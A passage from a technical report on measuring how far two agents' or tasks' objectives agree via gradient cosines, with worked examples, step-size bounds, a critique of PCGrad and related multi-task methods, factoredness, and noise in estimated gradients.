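| Targets | Mean cosine in the disc | Cosine at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | −0.53 | −1 |
| (−1/3, 0) and (1/3, 0) | 0.60 | −1 |
| (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) | 0.94 | −1 |

The averages rank the pairs correctly, unlike the cosine at the origin, but they depend on the size of the disc. For the first pair, increasing the radius from 1 to 10 raises the mean from −0.53 to 0.94. Moving the targets ten times closer together would have the same effect. Any two agents of this kind look almost perfectly aligned over a large enough region, because most of it is far from both targets.

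An average over a fixed region is a global measure, and it has the same problem that Sourbut and colleagues' formula has with the outcome in which both vendors win $10,000. Someone has to decide how much weight to give states that the agents may never visit. Making that choice is reasonable when comparing many pairs of agents in one well-defined environment, but it is harder to justify when the region has no natural boundary, as with the weights of a neural network.

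### Reporting the distance to efficiency

Along with the cosine, a researcher can report how far the state is from efficiency. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, relates two measures of this distance. The *stationarity gap*, G, is the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The *merit function* is the largest gain that every agent can get at once by moving to another state. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) uses G² to measure progress in training with several objectives.

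G requires only the gradients at the current state, whereas the merit function requires knowledge of the utilities elsewhere. Under suitable assumptions about curvature, the first limits the second. Suppose that along every line, each agent's gradient component in the direction of travel falls by at least μ per unit of distance. Then

largest gain for every agent at once ≤ G² / (2μ)

This is because the smallest gain in a group is never larger than a weighted average of the gains. Some weighted average of the utilities has a gradient of length G. It initially rises by at most G per unit of distance, and this rate falls by at least μ per unit, so its total rise is at most G² / (2μ). For the original two agents at (0, h), μ is 1 and G is h, so the bound is h² / 2, and a move to the origin achieves it. For concave utilities where μ may be zero, Sampaio proves a weaker bound, which is G times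 the largest distance from the current state to any maximiser of a weighted sum of the utilities.

*New merit functions for multiobjective optimization and their properties* (2020) says that such a measure should be zero at the solutions and positive elsewhere, be easy to compute, and limit how far away the nearest solution can be. These properties are useful for deciding when to stop an algorithm, but they do not make the measure a substitute for alignment. At the state (0, 3), the gap is 3 and the possible joint gain is 4.5 whether the targets are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) or at (−100, 0) and (100, 0), but the cosine is 0.8 in the first case and −0.998 in the second. At an efficient state, the gap is zero for every pair.

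The pairs differ at the origin in the length of their gradients, which the cosine discards. When the targets are 0.02 apart, each gradient has length 0.01 and each agent is only 0.00005 short of its highest possible utility. When they are 200 apart, the gradient length is 100 and the shortfall is 5,000. For agents at an efficient state, the size of each agent's shortfall is therefore more informative than the angle. Using it requires utilities with a common unit, or at least a sensible scale for each agent, and knowledge of each agent's highest possible utility.

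### Opposition that hides a distant gain

Sampaio's bounds depend on the utilities being concave. Without that assumption, the gap can be zero while large joint gains remain. Let the joint state be a single number x, and let

u₁ = x + x²

u₂ = −x + x²

At x = 0, the gradients are 1 and −1, so the cosine is −1 and G is zero. Nearby, one agent can gain only if the other loses. Yet at x = 2, the utilities are 6 and 2, up from 0 for both at x = 0. As x increases from 0, agent 2's utility first falls, reaching −0.25 at x = 0.5, and returns to 0 only at x = 1. Agents who agree only to small moves that benefit both will therefore never leave x = 0.

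*MOLE* (2022), a paper on searching for efficient states, distinguishes *locally efficient sets* that can trap a local search from those the search can leave. In this example, the locally efficient set is the states between −0.5 and 0.5. If an outside event pushed the agents just past either end, both would gain by continuing in the same direction. The set is not a trap in *MOLE*'s strict sense, but the agents cannot reach either end by mutual consent alone.

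With two or more variables, there are more possibilities. Schäpermeier, Grimme and Kerschke (2020), in *One PLOT to Show Them All*, draw maps of such problems by adding the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, at every point of a grid. The sum is zero wherever the gradients are exactly opposed. One of their examples has the costs

cost₁ = x⁴ − 2x² + 2y² + 1

cost₂ = (x + 0.5)² + (y − 2)²

Each agent's utility is the negative of its cost. Three states on the line y = 0.4 have a cosine of −1, but they have little else in common.

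| x | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | 0.33 | 2.75 | Efficient |
| 0.17 | 1.26 | 3.01 | Not even locally efficient |
| 0.77 | 0.49 | 4.16 | Locally efficient only |

At x = 0.77, no nearby state is better for both agents, but the more distant state at x = −0.94 is. At x = 0.17, a short move to (−0.1, 0.35) reduces both agents' costs, to 1.23 and 2.88. Schäpermeier and colleagues found that points like the one at x = 0.17 form ridges between the regions that lead to different locally efficient sets. The cosine is the same at a ridge as at a settled compromise, just as a function's slope is zero at both a maximum and a minimum.

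Second derivatives can identify the ridge. Lovison (2010), in *Singular Continuation*, uses a test from the mathematician Stephen Smale's work on optimising several functions. For two utilities with exactly opposed, nonzero gradients, it has three steps:

1. Find the positive weights that make the weighted sum of the gradients zero.
2. Take the same weighted sum of the two matrices of second derivatives.
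3. Check the curvature of this sum in every direction in which neither agent gains or loses to first order.

If the curvature is negative in all these directions, the state is locally efficient. If it is positive in any of them, both agents can gain by following a slightly curved path that starts in that direction. In the example, the ratio of the weights is 2 to 1 at all three states. The curvature is negative at x = −0.94 and x = 0.77, and positive at x = 0.17.

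The second-derivative test gives the same result at x = −0.94 and x = 0.77. Lovison makes the general point that derivatives at a state cannot show whether it is globally or only locally efficient, so one has to find all the locally efficient states and compare their utilities. A cosine of −1 that passes the test shows only that no small change offers joint gains.

Agreement can also be local. If u₁ = x and u₂ = x − x², both gradients are 1 at x = 0, so the cosine is +1. But u₂ peaks at x = 0.5, and beyond that point the cosine is −1. At x = 2, agent 1 has gained 2 and agent 2 has lost 2 relative to x = 0.

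Both utilities in this last example are concave. Concavity rules out distant joint gains from a state where the gradients are exactly opposed, but it does not prevent the first-order approximation from overestimating gains, as happens here.

### Two agents that share one solution

*Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025), a study from Salesforce's AI research group, describes an experiment close to the two-target example. Two small neural networks take turns revising the same answer. Each network is a single layer of *linear self-attention*, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Each was trained to imitate steps of gradient descent on linear regression problems, where the goal is to find the weights that best predict an output from several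 inputs.

Agent W sees examples that fit the weights w\*, and agent U sees examples that fit u\*. They start from a list of zeros. At each turn, the active agent takes the other's latest weights and moves them a small step towards a better fit to its own examples:

w(t + 1) = u(t) − η × S_W × (u(t) − w\*)

u(t + 1) = w(t + 1) − η × S_U × (w(t + 1) − u\*)

Here η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U are computed from the inputs in each agent's examples and determine how strongly that agent responds to errors in different directions. Cosentino and colleagues call them the agents' *prompt geometry*. In this report's terms, the weights are the joint state x, agent W's utility is −(x − w\*)ᵀS_W(x − w\*) / 2, and its curvature is −S_W. If S_W is a multiple of the identity matrix, the geometry is *isotropic*, meaning that errors in all directions count equally and W's gradient points straight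 at its target, w\*.

### Where the agents settle

Proposition 1 of the study gives the final errors. With Δ = u\* − w\* for the gap between the targets and S = S_W + S_U, the distances between the final weights and the two targets approach, as η goes to zero,

error of W = length of S⁻¹S_UΔ

error of U = length of S⁻¹S_WΔ

The formulas follow from the condition for coming to rest. The weights stop changing from one round to the next when each agent's step undoes the other's, which for small steps means

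S_W(x − w\*) + S_U(x − u\*) = 0

Solving for x gives a weighted average of the targets, with each agent having more influence in directions where its own geometry is stronger. If S_W is 9 and S_U is 1 in some direction, the final weights lie nine-tenths of the way from u\* to w\* in that direction. Researchers who know the examples and the targets can therefore calculate both errors before the agents interact.

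The resting condition also means that the two utility gradients sum to zero. If the targets differ and neither gradient vanishes, the agents end with a gradient cosine of −1.

Cosentino and colleagues show runs with angles of about 6°, 90° and 174° between the agents' targets. At 6°, both agents came close to their targets but did not quite reach them. At 90°, they settled on weights that suited neither, and the run at 174° looked similar. In every run, the geometry determined which agent ended up closer to its target. For small steps, the resting condition implies a final gradient cosine of −1 in all three runs, although the agents wanted nearly the same weights in the first and nearly opposite weights in the last. The runs can be distinguished by their final errors instead.

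The simplest case has equal isotropic geometries and targets of length 1. The agents then settle exactly halfway between the targets, and the final error of each is

half the length of Δ = sin(θ / 2)

where θ is the angle between the targets. For the three angles in the study, this gives 0.05, 0.71 and 1.00. Since both agents start at a distance of 1 from their targets, the pair at 174° has almost nothing to gain from the interaction.

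The formula supports measuring the cosine at a reference state, since the starting cosine predicts the final error exactly. But this prediction requires both assumptions. If the targets are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the angle between them is zero, yet each agent still ends at a distance of 1 from its target. Unequal geometries also affect the errors. Cosentino and colleagues write that isotropic geometries lead to identical errors, but their formulas imply this only if the geometries are also equally strong. If S_W is three times as large as S_U, agent U's error is three times agent W's.

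### What the angle in the study measures

θ is the angle between w\* and u\* as seen from the origin, where the agents start. It can differ from the angle between the agents' starting gradients, S_Ww\* and S_Uu\*. The two angles are guaranteed to be equal only if both geometries are isotropic.

Suppose that both agents have the target (1, 1), but S_W multiplies the two entries by 1 and 9 while S_U multiplies them by 9 and 1. The angle between the targets is zero, but the starting gradients are (1, 9) and (9, 1), which have a cosine of 0.22 and an angle of 77 degrees. The agents want to fix different errors first, but both will reach (1, 1) with no error.

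This gap is probably substantial in the study's setting. Its networks use 10 weights and 20 examples, and random data of that size are far from isotropic. If the two agents' examples are drawn independently, the starting gradient cosine is, by a rough calculation, about 0.65 times the cosine between the targets. The three runs would then have started with gradients about 50, 90 and 130 degrees apart, instead of 6, 90 and 174.

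Corollary 2 relates the final errors to the angle between the targets for any geometry. For agent U, up to an amount that vanishes with the step size,

α × min(1, √(1 − cos θ)) ≤ error of U / √(|w\*|² + |u\*|²) ≤ β × max(1, √(1 − cos θ))

where |w\*| is the length of w\*, and α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which S⁻¹S_W can change the length of a vector. Agent W has a corresponding pair of bounds. The lower bound rises until θ reaches 90° and then stays level, whereas the upper bound is level until 90° and then rises.

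Cosentino and colleagues conclude that each agent's error grows with the angle, and their plot of 1,000 interactions shows this pattern. But the corollary proves only that the bounds on the error grow, and one agent's error can fall as the angle widens. With the geometries from the last example, w\* = (1, 0) and u\* = (0, 1), the targets are 90 degrees apart and agent U's error is 0.91. Moving u\* to (−1, 0) puts the targets 180 degrees apart but lowers U's error to 0.20, because the whole disagreement then lies in the direction where U's geometry is stronger. Agent W's error rises from 0.91 to 1.80.

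### A helper with a changing target

In another version of the model, agent U has no fixed target and chooses a new one at every turn to help agent W. Cosentino and colleagues prove that if U knows W's geometry and the step size, it can work out W's remaining error from W's last step and then choose a temporary target that takes the weights directly to w\*.

The helper's gradient for this temporary target points straight at w\*, but W's gradient usually does not, because W's utility is steeper in some directions than in others. If S_W multiplies the two entries by 1 and 9 and the weights still have to change by (1, 1), W's gradient is (1, 9), and its cosine with the helper's gradient is 0.78. A second agent that shared W's utility would have a cosine of 1 and would follow W's gradient, which in small steps corrects the second weight long before the first.

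These results concern synthetic regression problems, and Cosentino and colleagues say they do not directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended tasks such as writing or reasoning. The resting condition, however, applies to any two agents that alternately take small gradient steps on a shared state and come to rest in its interior.

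## Large steps

If the cosine is positive, agent 2 gains when agent 1 takes a small enough step along its own gradient. How small the step must be depends on the curvature of agent 2's utility.

Suppose that agent 2's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the step begins, agent 2 gains at a rate of (length of g₂) × cos θ. After a distance d, this rate has fallen by at most L × d. Over a move of length e, therefore,

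gain of agent 2 ≥ e × (length of g₂) × cos θ − L × e² / 2

If agent 1 moves by t times its gradient, then e is t × (length of g₁), and the right-hand side is positive when

t < 2 × cos θ × (length of g₂) / (L × length of g₁)

For the two agents with targets at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), L is 1. At the state (0, 1.2), their gradients are (−1, −1.2) and (1, −1.2). These have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.18, so the limit on t is 0.36. A step with t = 1 reaches agent 1's target.

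| t | Gain of agent 1 | Predicted gain of agent 2 | Actual gain of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.44 | −0.78 |

Agent 2 does best if agent 1 stops halfway to the limit. The full step lowers agent 2's utility by 0.78, although the gradients predict a gain of 0.44. For these agents, a full step from anywhere on the y-axis helps the other agent only if the cosine is above 0.5.

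The limit is exact here because the utilities curve equally in all directions. Usually it is lower than it needs to be. With both vendors at the airport, L is 140 for vendor 2, and the limit formula guarantees that vendor 2 gains from a step along vendor 1's gradient until p reaches 1.08, which is outside the square. If vendor 2's profit formula is extended beyond the square, the gain stays positive until p = 2.29.

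When the cosine is negative, agent 2 is sure to lose from any step shorter than a limit of the same form, with the cosine replaced by its absolute value. With u₁ = x + x² and u₂ = −x + x², the limit for a step from x = 0 is 1, and agent 2's utility stays below its starting value until x = 1.

A cosine of 0.9 may therefore be reliable over a shorter distance than a cosine of 0.1 if the curvature is much stronger in the first case. In practice, L has to hold along the whole path, so the gradients at the current state are not enough to determine it.

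### When the size of a step does not matter

In a finite game, each player has a fixed list of actions, and a *mixed strategy* gives the probability of each. A player's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of the player's payoff times the probabilities of the actions that produce that outcome. If only one player changes strategy, everyone's expected utility is linear in that player's strategy, so the first-order approximation is exact for a change of any size.

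If both vendors are at the airport and vendor 1 alone moves to the beach for certain, their profits rise by $480 and $40. If vendor 2 alone moves, their profits rise by $120 and $160. The gradients predict these gains exactly. They overestimate the gains only when both vendors move, because the pq terms cause an error only when both probabilities change.

In a finite game, when one agent moves alone along its own-control gradient, the corresponding part of the dot product gives the sign of the effect on the other agent for a step of any permitted length. The full cosine has no such guarantee, which is a point in favour of the own-control comparison.

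### Agents who agree and still collide

Two colleagues receive the same email, and both want exactly one of them to answer it. If they answer independently with probabilities p and q, each has the utility

u = p + q − 2pq

which is the chance that exactly one of them acts. At p = q = 0.2, this is 0.32. Both gradients are (0.6, 0.6), so the cosine is +1. If either colleague alone decides to answer for certain, the utility rises to 0.8, as predicted. If both decide to, the sender gets two answers and the utility is 0. The first-order prediction for this joint change is 1.28, which is not even a possible probability.

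L is 2 in this game, so by the step-size limit a joint step along the gradient is sure to help both colleagues while t is below 1, that is, until both probabilities reach 0.8. At 0.8 the utility is back to its starting value of 0.32, and a larger step leaves both worse off than before.

The colleagues have the same utility function, so their interests do not conflict. They have a coordination problem, because each one's plan is good only if the other does not carry out the same plan. In a coordination problem, unlike a conflict, some plan for the whole joint state would satisfy everyone. "You answer and I won't" gives both colleagues a utility of 1, whereas no plan can improve a constant-sum game for both players. Taking turns is enough to solve the colleagues' problem, since once one has committed to answering, the other's utility falls with q and the other stays silent. A conflict calls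 for compensation or an enforceable contract.

Small steps avoid the collapse, but if the colleagues start with equal probabilities and both follow the gradient, they end at p = q = 0.5, where the gradient is zero and the utility is only 0.5. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen et al., 2021) proves a more general result about such symmetry. In its game, an even number n of agents is split into two halves, and the only rewarded joint actions are the two in which one half acts and the other does not. If all agents must use the same policy, they can achieve at most 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is one half for two agents, as with the colleagues, and one eighth for four.

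Kuba and colleagues also give an example with continuous actions. Two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with a variance of 1, and both receive the product of the two numbers. Agent 1's mean starts at −0.25 and agent 2's at 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. Each agent may shift its mean by up to 1. Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75, and agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but together they lower it to −0.56.

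When two agents with the same utility both follow its gradient, the utility has to rise at first, so the paper is not quite right to describe the reward as decreasing in the joint update direction. Here the utility rises to 0 by the time each mean has shifted by 0.25, and it drops below its starting value only after a shift of 0.5. The reward fell because the agents' step was too large, although its direction was good.

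### Neural policies and trust regions

When agents are neural networks, expected utility is not linear in one agent's weights, as it is in one agent's mixed strategy. The weights pass through non-linear functions before they become probabilities, so doubling a change in the weights does not double the change in behaviour. An agent also uses its policy many times in one run through an environment, so its expected return contains products of its own probabilities.

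Suppose one colleague sees the same email twice, answers it each time with probability p, and again wants to send exactly one answer. The chance of success is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.2, a small increase in p raises this chance, but a jump to p = 1 lowers it from 0.32 to 0. A single agent that reuses one probability is in the same position as two agents who change together.

A *trust region* is a limit on how far a policy may change in one update. The theory behind it, which Kuba and colleagues restate for a single agent, resembles the step-size bound:

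new return ≥ predicted return − C × divergence

The predicted return assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the action probabilities change in the state where they change most. For a small change, it is about half the squared Fisher length. The constant C is 4γA / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later, and A is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A, so the formula guarantees an improvement only for tiny updates. Practical algorithms cap the divergence at a chosen value or clip the changes in the probabilities, which gives up the strict guarantee.

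The penalty grows when several agents change at once. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on one agent's return for games in which the agents may have different goals. If an agent and its opponent each change their action probabilities by at most a small amount a, the penalty is proportional to (2a − a²)² instead of a², nearly four times as large.

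This bound makes predictions about simultaneous changes reliable, but it does not ensure that the changes benefit the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players lose when each takes a small step towards defection, and a tighter trust region only slows their losses.

Two remedies for simultaneous updates show the same division. Wen et al. treat each update as a small game in which each agent can keep its old policy or adopt the new one. They then mix each agent's old and new policies according to an equilibrium of that game. For the two colleagues at p = q = 0.2, with "always answer" as the new policy, the utility is 0.32 if neither switches, 0.8 if one does and 0 if both do. In two of the equilibria, exactly one colleague switches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the small game is another prisoner's dilemma, so both players still move towards defection.

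Kuba and colleagues let the agents update one at a time, each taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. An agent can always leave its policy unchanged, so in theory the shared return never falls. In the example with normal distributions, agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75, agent 2 then raises its mean to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.94. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) still builds on this scheme.

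The guarantee requires all agents to share one reward. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) adds costs that the agents must keep within limits. Each agent predicts its effect on the costs without knowing the others' new policies, which works only if all the policy changes are small.

### Gradient surgery

Large steps were also the starting point for PCGrad. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that learn several tasks, each with its own loss. They point out that a negative cosine does no harm by itself, because the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. Their hypothesis is that training suffers when three conditions coincide, which they call the "tragic triad":

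- The gradients have a negative cosine.
- One gradient is much longer than the other and dominates the sum.
- The total loss has high positive curvature along the step.

The first-order approximation then overestimates the gain for the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other.

PCGrad removes the first condition by cutting the opposing component out of each conflicting gradient before adding the gradients up. With more than two tasks, it corrects each gradient against the others in random order. For two conflicting tasks, the update follows

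(1 − cos θ / R) × g₁ + (1 − R × cos θ) × g₂

where R is the length of g₁ divided by the length of g₂. This formula, from the paper's appendix, is revealing. If the gradients have equal lengths, both weights are 1 − cos θ, so PCGrad moves in the same direction as the plain sum and merely takes a longer step. For (3, 4) and (0, −5), the plain sum is (3, −1) and PCGrad gives (5.4, −1.8). If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂ and the cosine is −0.5, the weights are 1.05 and 6. For two tasks, then, PCGrad is a rule that gives the shorter gradient more weight when the two conflict.

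Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two convex losses if t is at most 1/L, where L now limits the rate of change of the total gradient. It ends either at the lowest total loss or at a state where the cosine is −1 and the corrected gradients vanish. A second theorem compares one PCGrad step with one plain step of the same size t. PCGrad leaves the total loss no higher than the plain step does if

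1. cos θ ≤ −Φ, where Φ = 2 × (length of g₁) × (length of g₂) / (sum of their squared lengths);
2. ℓ ≥ ξL, where ξ = (1 − cos² θ) × (length of g₁ − g₂)² / (length of g₁ + g₂)²;
3. t ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξL).

Here ℓ is a lower bound on the average curvature along the plain step. Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and falls towards 0 as their lengths differ more, so the first condition combines conflict with unequal lengths. The second condition requires high curvature.

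The third condition greatly weakens the theorem. It requires t to be at least 2/ℓ, and under the theorem's assumptions a plain step that long cannot lower the total loss. The theorem therefore shows only that PCGrad does no worse than a plain step that is too long to lower the loss. It does not show that PCGrad lowers the loss. No step size meets the conditions of both theorems. With R = 10 and a cosine of −0.5, ξ is about 0.91, and t must be at least 23.5/L even if ℓ equals L. That is nearly twelve times the size at which a plain step can no longer lower the loss.

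The experiments were more encouraging.

| Test | Comparison | With PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 20 tasks (accuracy) | 67.7% with separate training | 71% |
| The same, with a routing network | 74.7% without PCGrad | 77.5% |
| 40 attributes of faces (error) | 8.95% with an earlier multi-task method | 8.69% |
| 10 robot-arm tasks | Single network did not learn half of them | All learned |
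| 50 robot-arm tasks | Single network did not learn half of them | About 70% learned |

Agents trained separately on each robot task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Yu and colleagues tracked the triad over the first 100 iterations on two of the robot tasks. When an update had a negative cosine, the first condition of the theorem usually held until PCGrad began to solve the second task, and held less often afterwards. This fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't separate the effect of conflict between the gradients from the effect of their unequal lengths.

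### Later tests of gradient surgery

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to find the best trade-offs between the two tasks that fixed weights can achieve. PCGrad and four other multi-task methods only matched these trade-offs, and in most runs the methods' implicit task weights barely changed. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. The choice of learning rates to try could affect results six to seven times as much as the random seed, so some published gains may come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

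The robot results are less clear. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the rewards in the benchmark Yu and colleagues used later changed without documentation, so many published scores can't be compared. When they reran five methods, PCGrad was among the top two on the 10-task set. On 50 tasks, its lead was much larger with the old rewards than with the new ones, which have similar scales across tasks. This is what one would expect if PCGrad mainly corrects for unequal gradient lengths.

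In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a different learning algorithm and thousands of parallel simulations. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad succeeded 59.7% of the time and plain training 63.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. FAMO, which only adapts the tasks' weights, succeeded 74.5% of the time. Joshi and colleagues found conflicts mainly in the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, rather than the network that chooses actions.

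So PCGrad is best seen as one way of setting weights, which can help when tasks differ greatly in scale and nobody has tuned the weights by hand. It also changes the gradients only when their cosine is negative. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trains a model on several formulations of the same task, and the cosines between the formulations' gradients are consistently positive. Many individual entries of these gradients still have opposite signs, so its method compares signs entry by entry.

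### Measuring the effect of an actual step

Another option is to take the step and see what happens to the other agent. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) does this for tasks that share a network, and calls the result *inter-task affinity*. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) writes such a measure as

affinity of task 1 to task 2 = 1 − (loss of task 2 after a step on task 1) / (loss of task 2 before it)

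If the loss is the negative of utility, agent 2's loss at (0, 1.2) is 1.22. The affinity is +0.03 for a step with t = 0.18 and −0.64 for the full step, although the cosine is 0.18 at the start of both. The joint affinity of successive steps is 1 minus the product of their loss ratios. If the first step has affinity 0.1 and the second has affinity −0.2, their loss ratios are 0.9 and 1.2, and their joint affinity is 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08.

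Affinity accounts for curvature and can differ between the two directions, since agent 1 may help agent 2 more than agent 2 helps agent 1. But it describes only the step an agent took. It also requires a loss with a natural zero, because adding 1 to every loss changes the ratio.

It also does not make the cosine redundant in theory. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* proves, for convex losses, that if task b has a higher affinity to task a than task c does, then a combined step on a and b lowers a's loss more than a combined step on a and c. The proof requires the cosine between the gradients of a and c to be below a bound that approaches −1 as the step size shrinks, so for small steps the guarantee covers only cases where those two gradients are almost exactly opposed.

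Some measures lie between the cosine and a full lookahead. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) takes the dot product of one task's gradient with the parameter change produced by training on another task, and divides it by the first task's loss. This accounts for the length of the update but not for curvature. The score varies so much from step to step that the method averages it over many steps. *ChemOPD* (2026), a paper on training models for chemistry, computes similar scores from gradients alone but groups its tasks by cosine to reduce the influence of gradient lengths. How well any of these scores predicts the outcome of a whole training run must be tested separately.

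### Factoredness

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a measure that needs no gradients. They studied groups of agents in which each agent pursues a private utility and a designer cares about a *world utility*, such as total profit. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system *factored* if a change by a single agent never lowers the world utility when it raises that agent's private utility. The change may be of any size and may lower other agents' private utilities.

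The *degree of factoredness* measures this as the share of an agent's possible moves for which the changes in the two utilities have the same sign. In the vendor example, the world utility is the vendors' total profit. If vendor 1 is at the airport, vendor 2 gains $160 by moving to the beach, and the total rises by $280. If vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2 still gains $20 by moving there, but the total falls by $280. Counting both cases equally, vendor 2's degree of factoredness is 50%, and so is vendor 1's.

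For small moves in random directions, the share of agreement is 1 − θ / 180°, where θ is the angle between the gradients of the two utilities with respect to the agent's own variables. Factoredness extends this measure to moves of any length. Any increasing transformation of a utility leaves it unchanged, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes for fully factored systems. This holds even if the transformation has zero slope at some points, where the cosine would be undefined. Full factoredness also doesn't depend on coordinates, but a share below 100% depends on how one weights the possible moves and counts a trivial disagreement as heavily as a disastrous one.

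A designer who can choose the private utilities can make the system fully factored. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes *difference utilities*, which equal the world utility minus a term that the agent cannot affect. Any move by the agent then changes both utilities by the same amount. One version, the *wonderful life utility*, roughly subtracts what the world utility would be if the agent did not exist. Without vendor 2, vendor 1 would earn $240 at the airport and $600 at the beach, so vendor 2's new utilities are as follows.

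| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Total profit | Total without vendor 2 | Vendor 2's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 160 | 240 | −80 |
| Airport | Beach | 440 | 240 | 200 |
| Beach | Airport | 680 | 600 | 80 |
| Beach | Beach | 400 | 600 | −200 |

Vendor 2 now prefers whichever site vendor 1 has left free, which is also best for the total.

Giving every agent the world utility would also make the system fully factored, but in a large group each agent would struggle to detect its own effect among everyone else's. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls the ease of detecting this effect *learnability*, and says a system generally cannot have both perfect learnability and perfect factoredness. The closer the agents are to an equilibrium, the more the designer should favour factoredness.

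Factoredness only concerns changes by one agent at a time, so it does not rule out collisions. The two colleagues share a single utility, so their system is fully factored if that utility is also the world utility. They can still both answer the email, or settle at p = q = 0.5, where neither can gain by changing alone and half of their attempts fail.

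## Measured gradient angles and what they predict

The gradients in the vendor example are exact because the payoffs are known. For agents or tasks that use neural networks, researchers have to estimate each gradient by averaging over a batch, which is a sample of data or episodes. The error in each estimate changes the measured angle.

### How sampling noise shrinks the cosine

Write the two estimates as g₁ + e₁ and g₂ + e₂, and suppose that the errors average zero and come from separate samples. Then

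(g₁ + e₁) · (g₂ + e₂) = g₁ · g₂ + g₁ · e₂ + e₁ · g₂ + e₁ · e₂

The last three terms average zero, so the estimated dot product is right on average. The estimated lengths are too large, because the squared length of g₁ + e₁ averages the squared length of g₁ plus the average squared length of e₁. Let r be the ratio of the second quantity to the first, or noise power divided by signal power. If r is the same for both gradients and there are many variables,

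measured cosine ≈ true cosine / (1 + r)

Independent noise in two gradient estimates shrinks the measured cosine to about the true cosine divided by √((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the ratios of noise power to signal power in each estimate. When the noise power is nine times the signal power in both, a true cosine of 0.8 gives a measured cosine of about 0.08, so an angle of 37 degrees looks like one of 85 degrees.

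A larger batch helps because averaging over k times as many independent examples divides r by k.

| Batch size, relative to the first row | Noise power ÷ signal power | Measured cosine when the true cosine is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Averaging many cosines from small batches does not help, because each is biased toward zero and the average converges to the same biased value, 0.08. The fix is to average the gradients first and then take the cosine, keeping the joint state fixed throughout.

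A researcher can also measure r and correct for it. Two independent estimates of the same gradient have a cosine of about 1 / (1 + r), which is 0.1 in the first row. Dividing the measured 0.08 by √(0.1 × 0.1) recovers the true 0.8. Statisticians use the same correction for correlations between unreliable measurements. The correction is unreliable when the cosine between two estimates of the same gradient is close to zero, because the divisor is then mostly noise.

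The problem gets worse as training succeeds and the gradients shrink. If an agent's gradient halves in length and the noise stays the same, r quadruples. Reinforcement learning is especially noisy because returns depend on chance events and on long sequences of actions. Ilyas and co-authors reported in 2018 that the gradient estimates in common policy-learning algorithms correlated poorly with the true gradient.

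### Noise that both estimates share

Researchers often compute both gradients from the same batch, so that e₁ and e₂ are related. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the formula becomes

measured cosine ≈ (true cosine + r × ρ) / (1 + r)

With r = 9 and ρ = 0.5, a true cosine of −0.5 gives a measured cosine of +0.40. As r grows, the measured cosine approaches ρ, whatever the true cosine is.

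Such errors arise easily in reinforcement learning. A standard gradient estimate multiplies each episode's return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, then averages over episodes. Adding 10 to every return of both agents does not change their preferences or their true gradients, because the log-probability gradient has an expected value of zero. But its average over a finite sample is not exactly zero, and ten times that average is added to both estimates. This shared term can make two opposed agents look aligned. Most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average return, which removes much of this effect.

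Shared samples can also help. In a zero-sum game, agent 2's return is always the negative of agent 1's, so gradients estimated from the same episodes have a cosine of exactly −1, however small the sample. With separate samples and r = 9, the measured cosine would be only −0.1. A safe procedure is to split the sample in half, take the dot product of agent 1's gradient from one half with agent 2's from the other, and correct for r as above.

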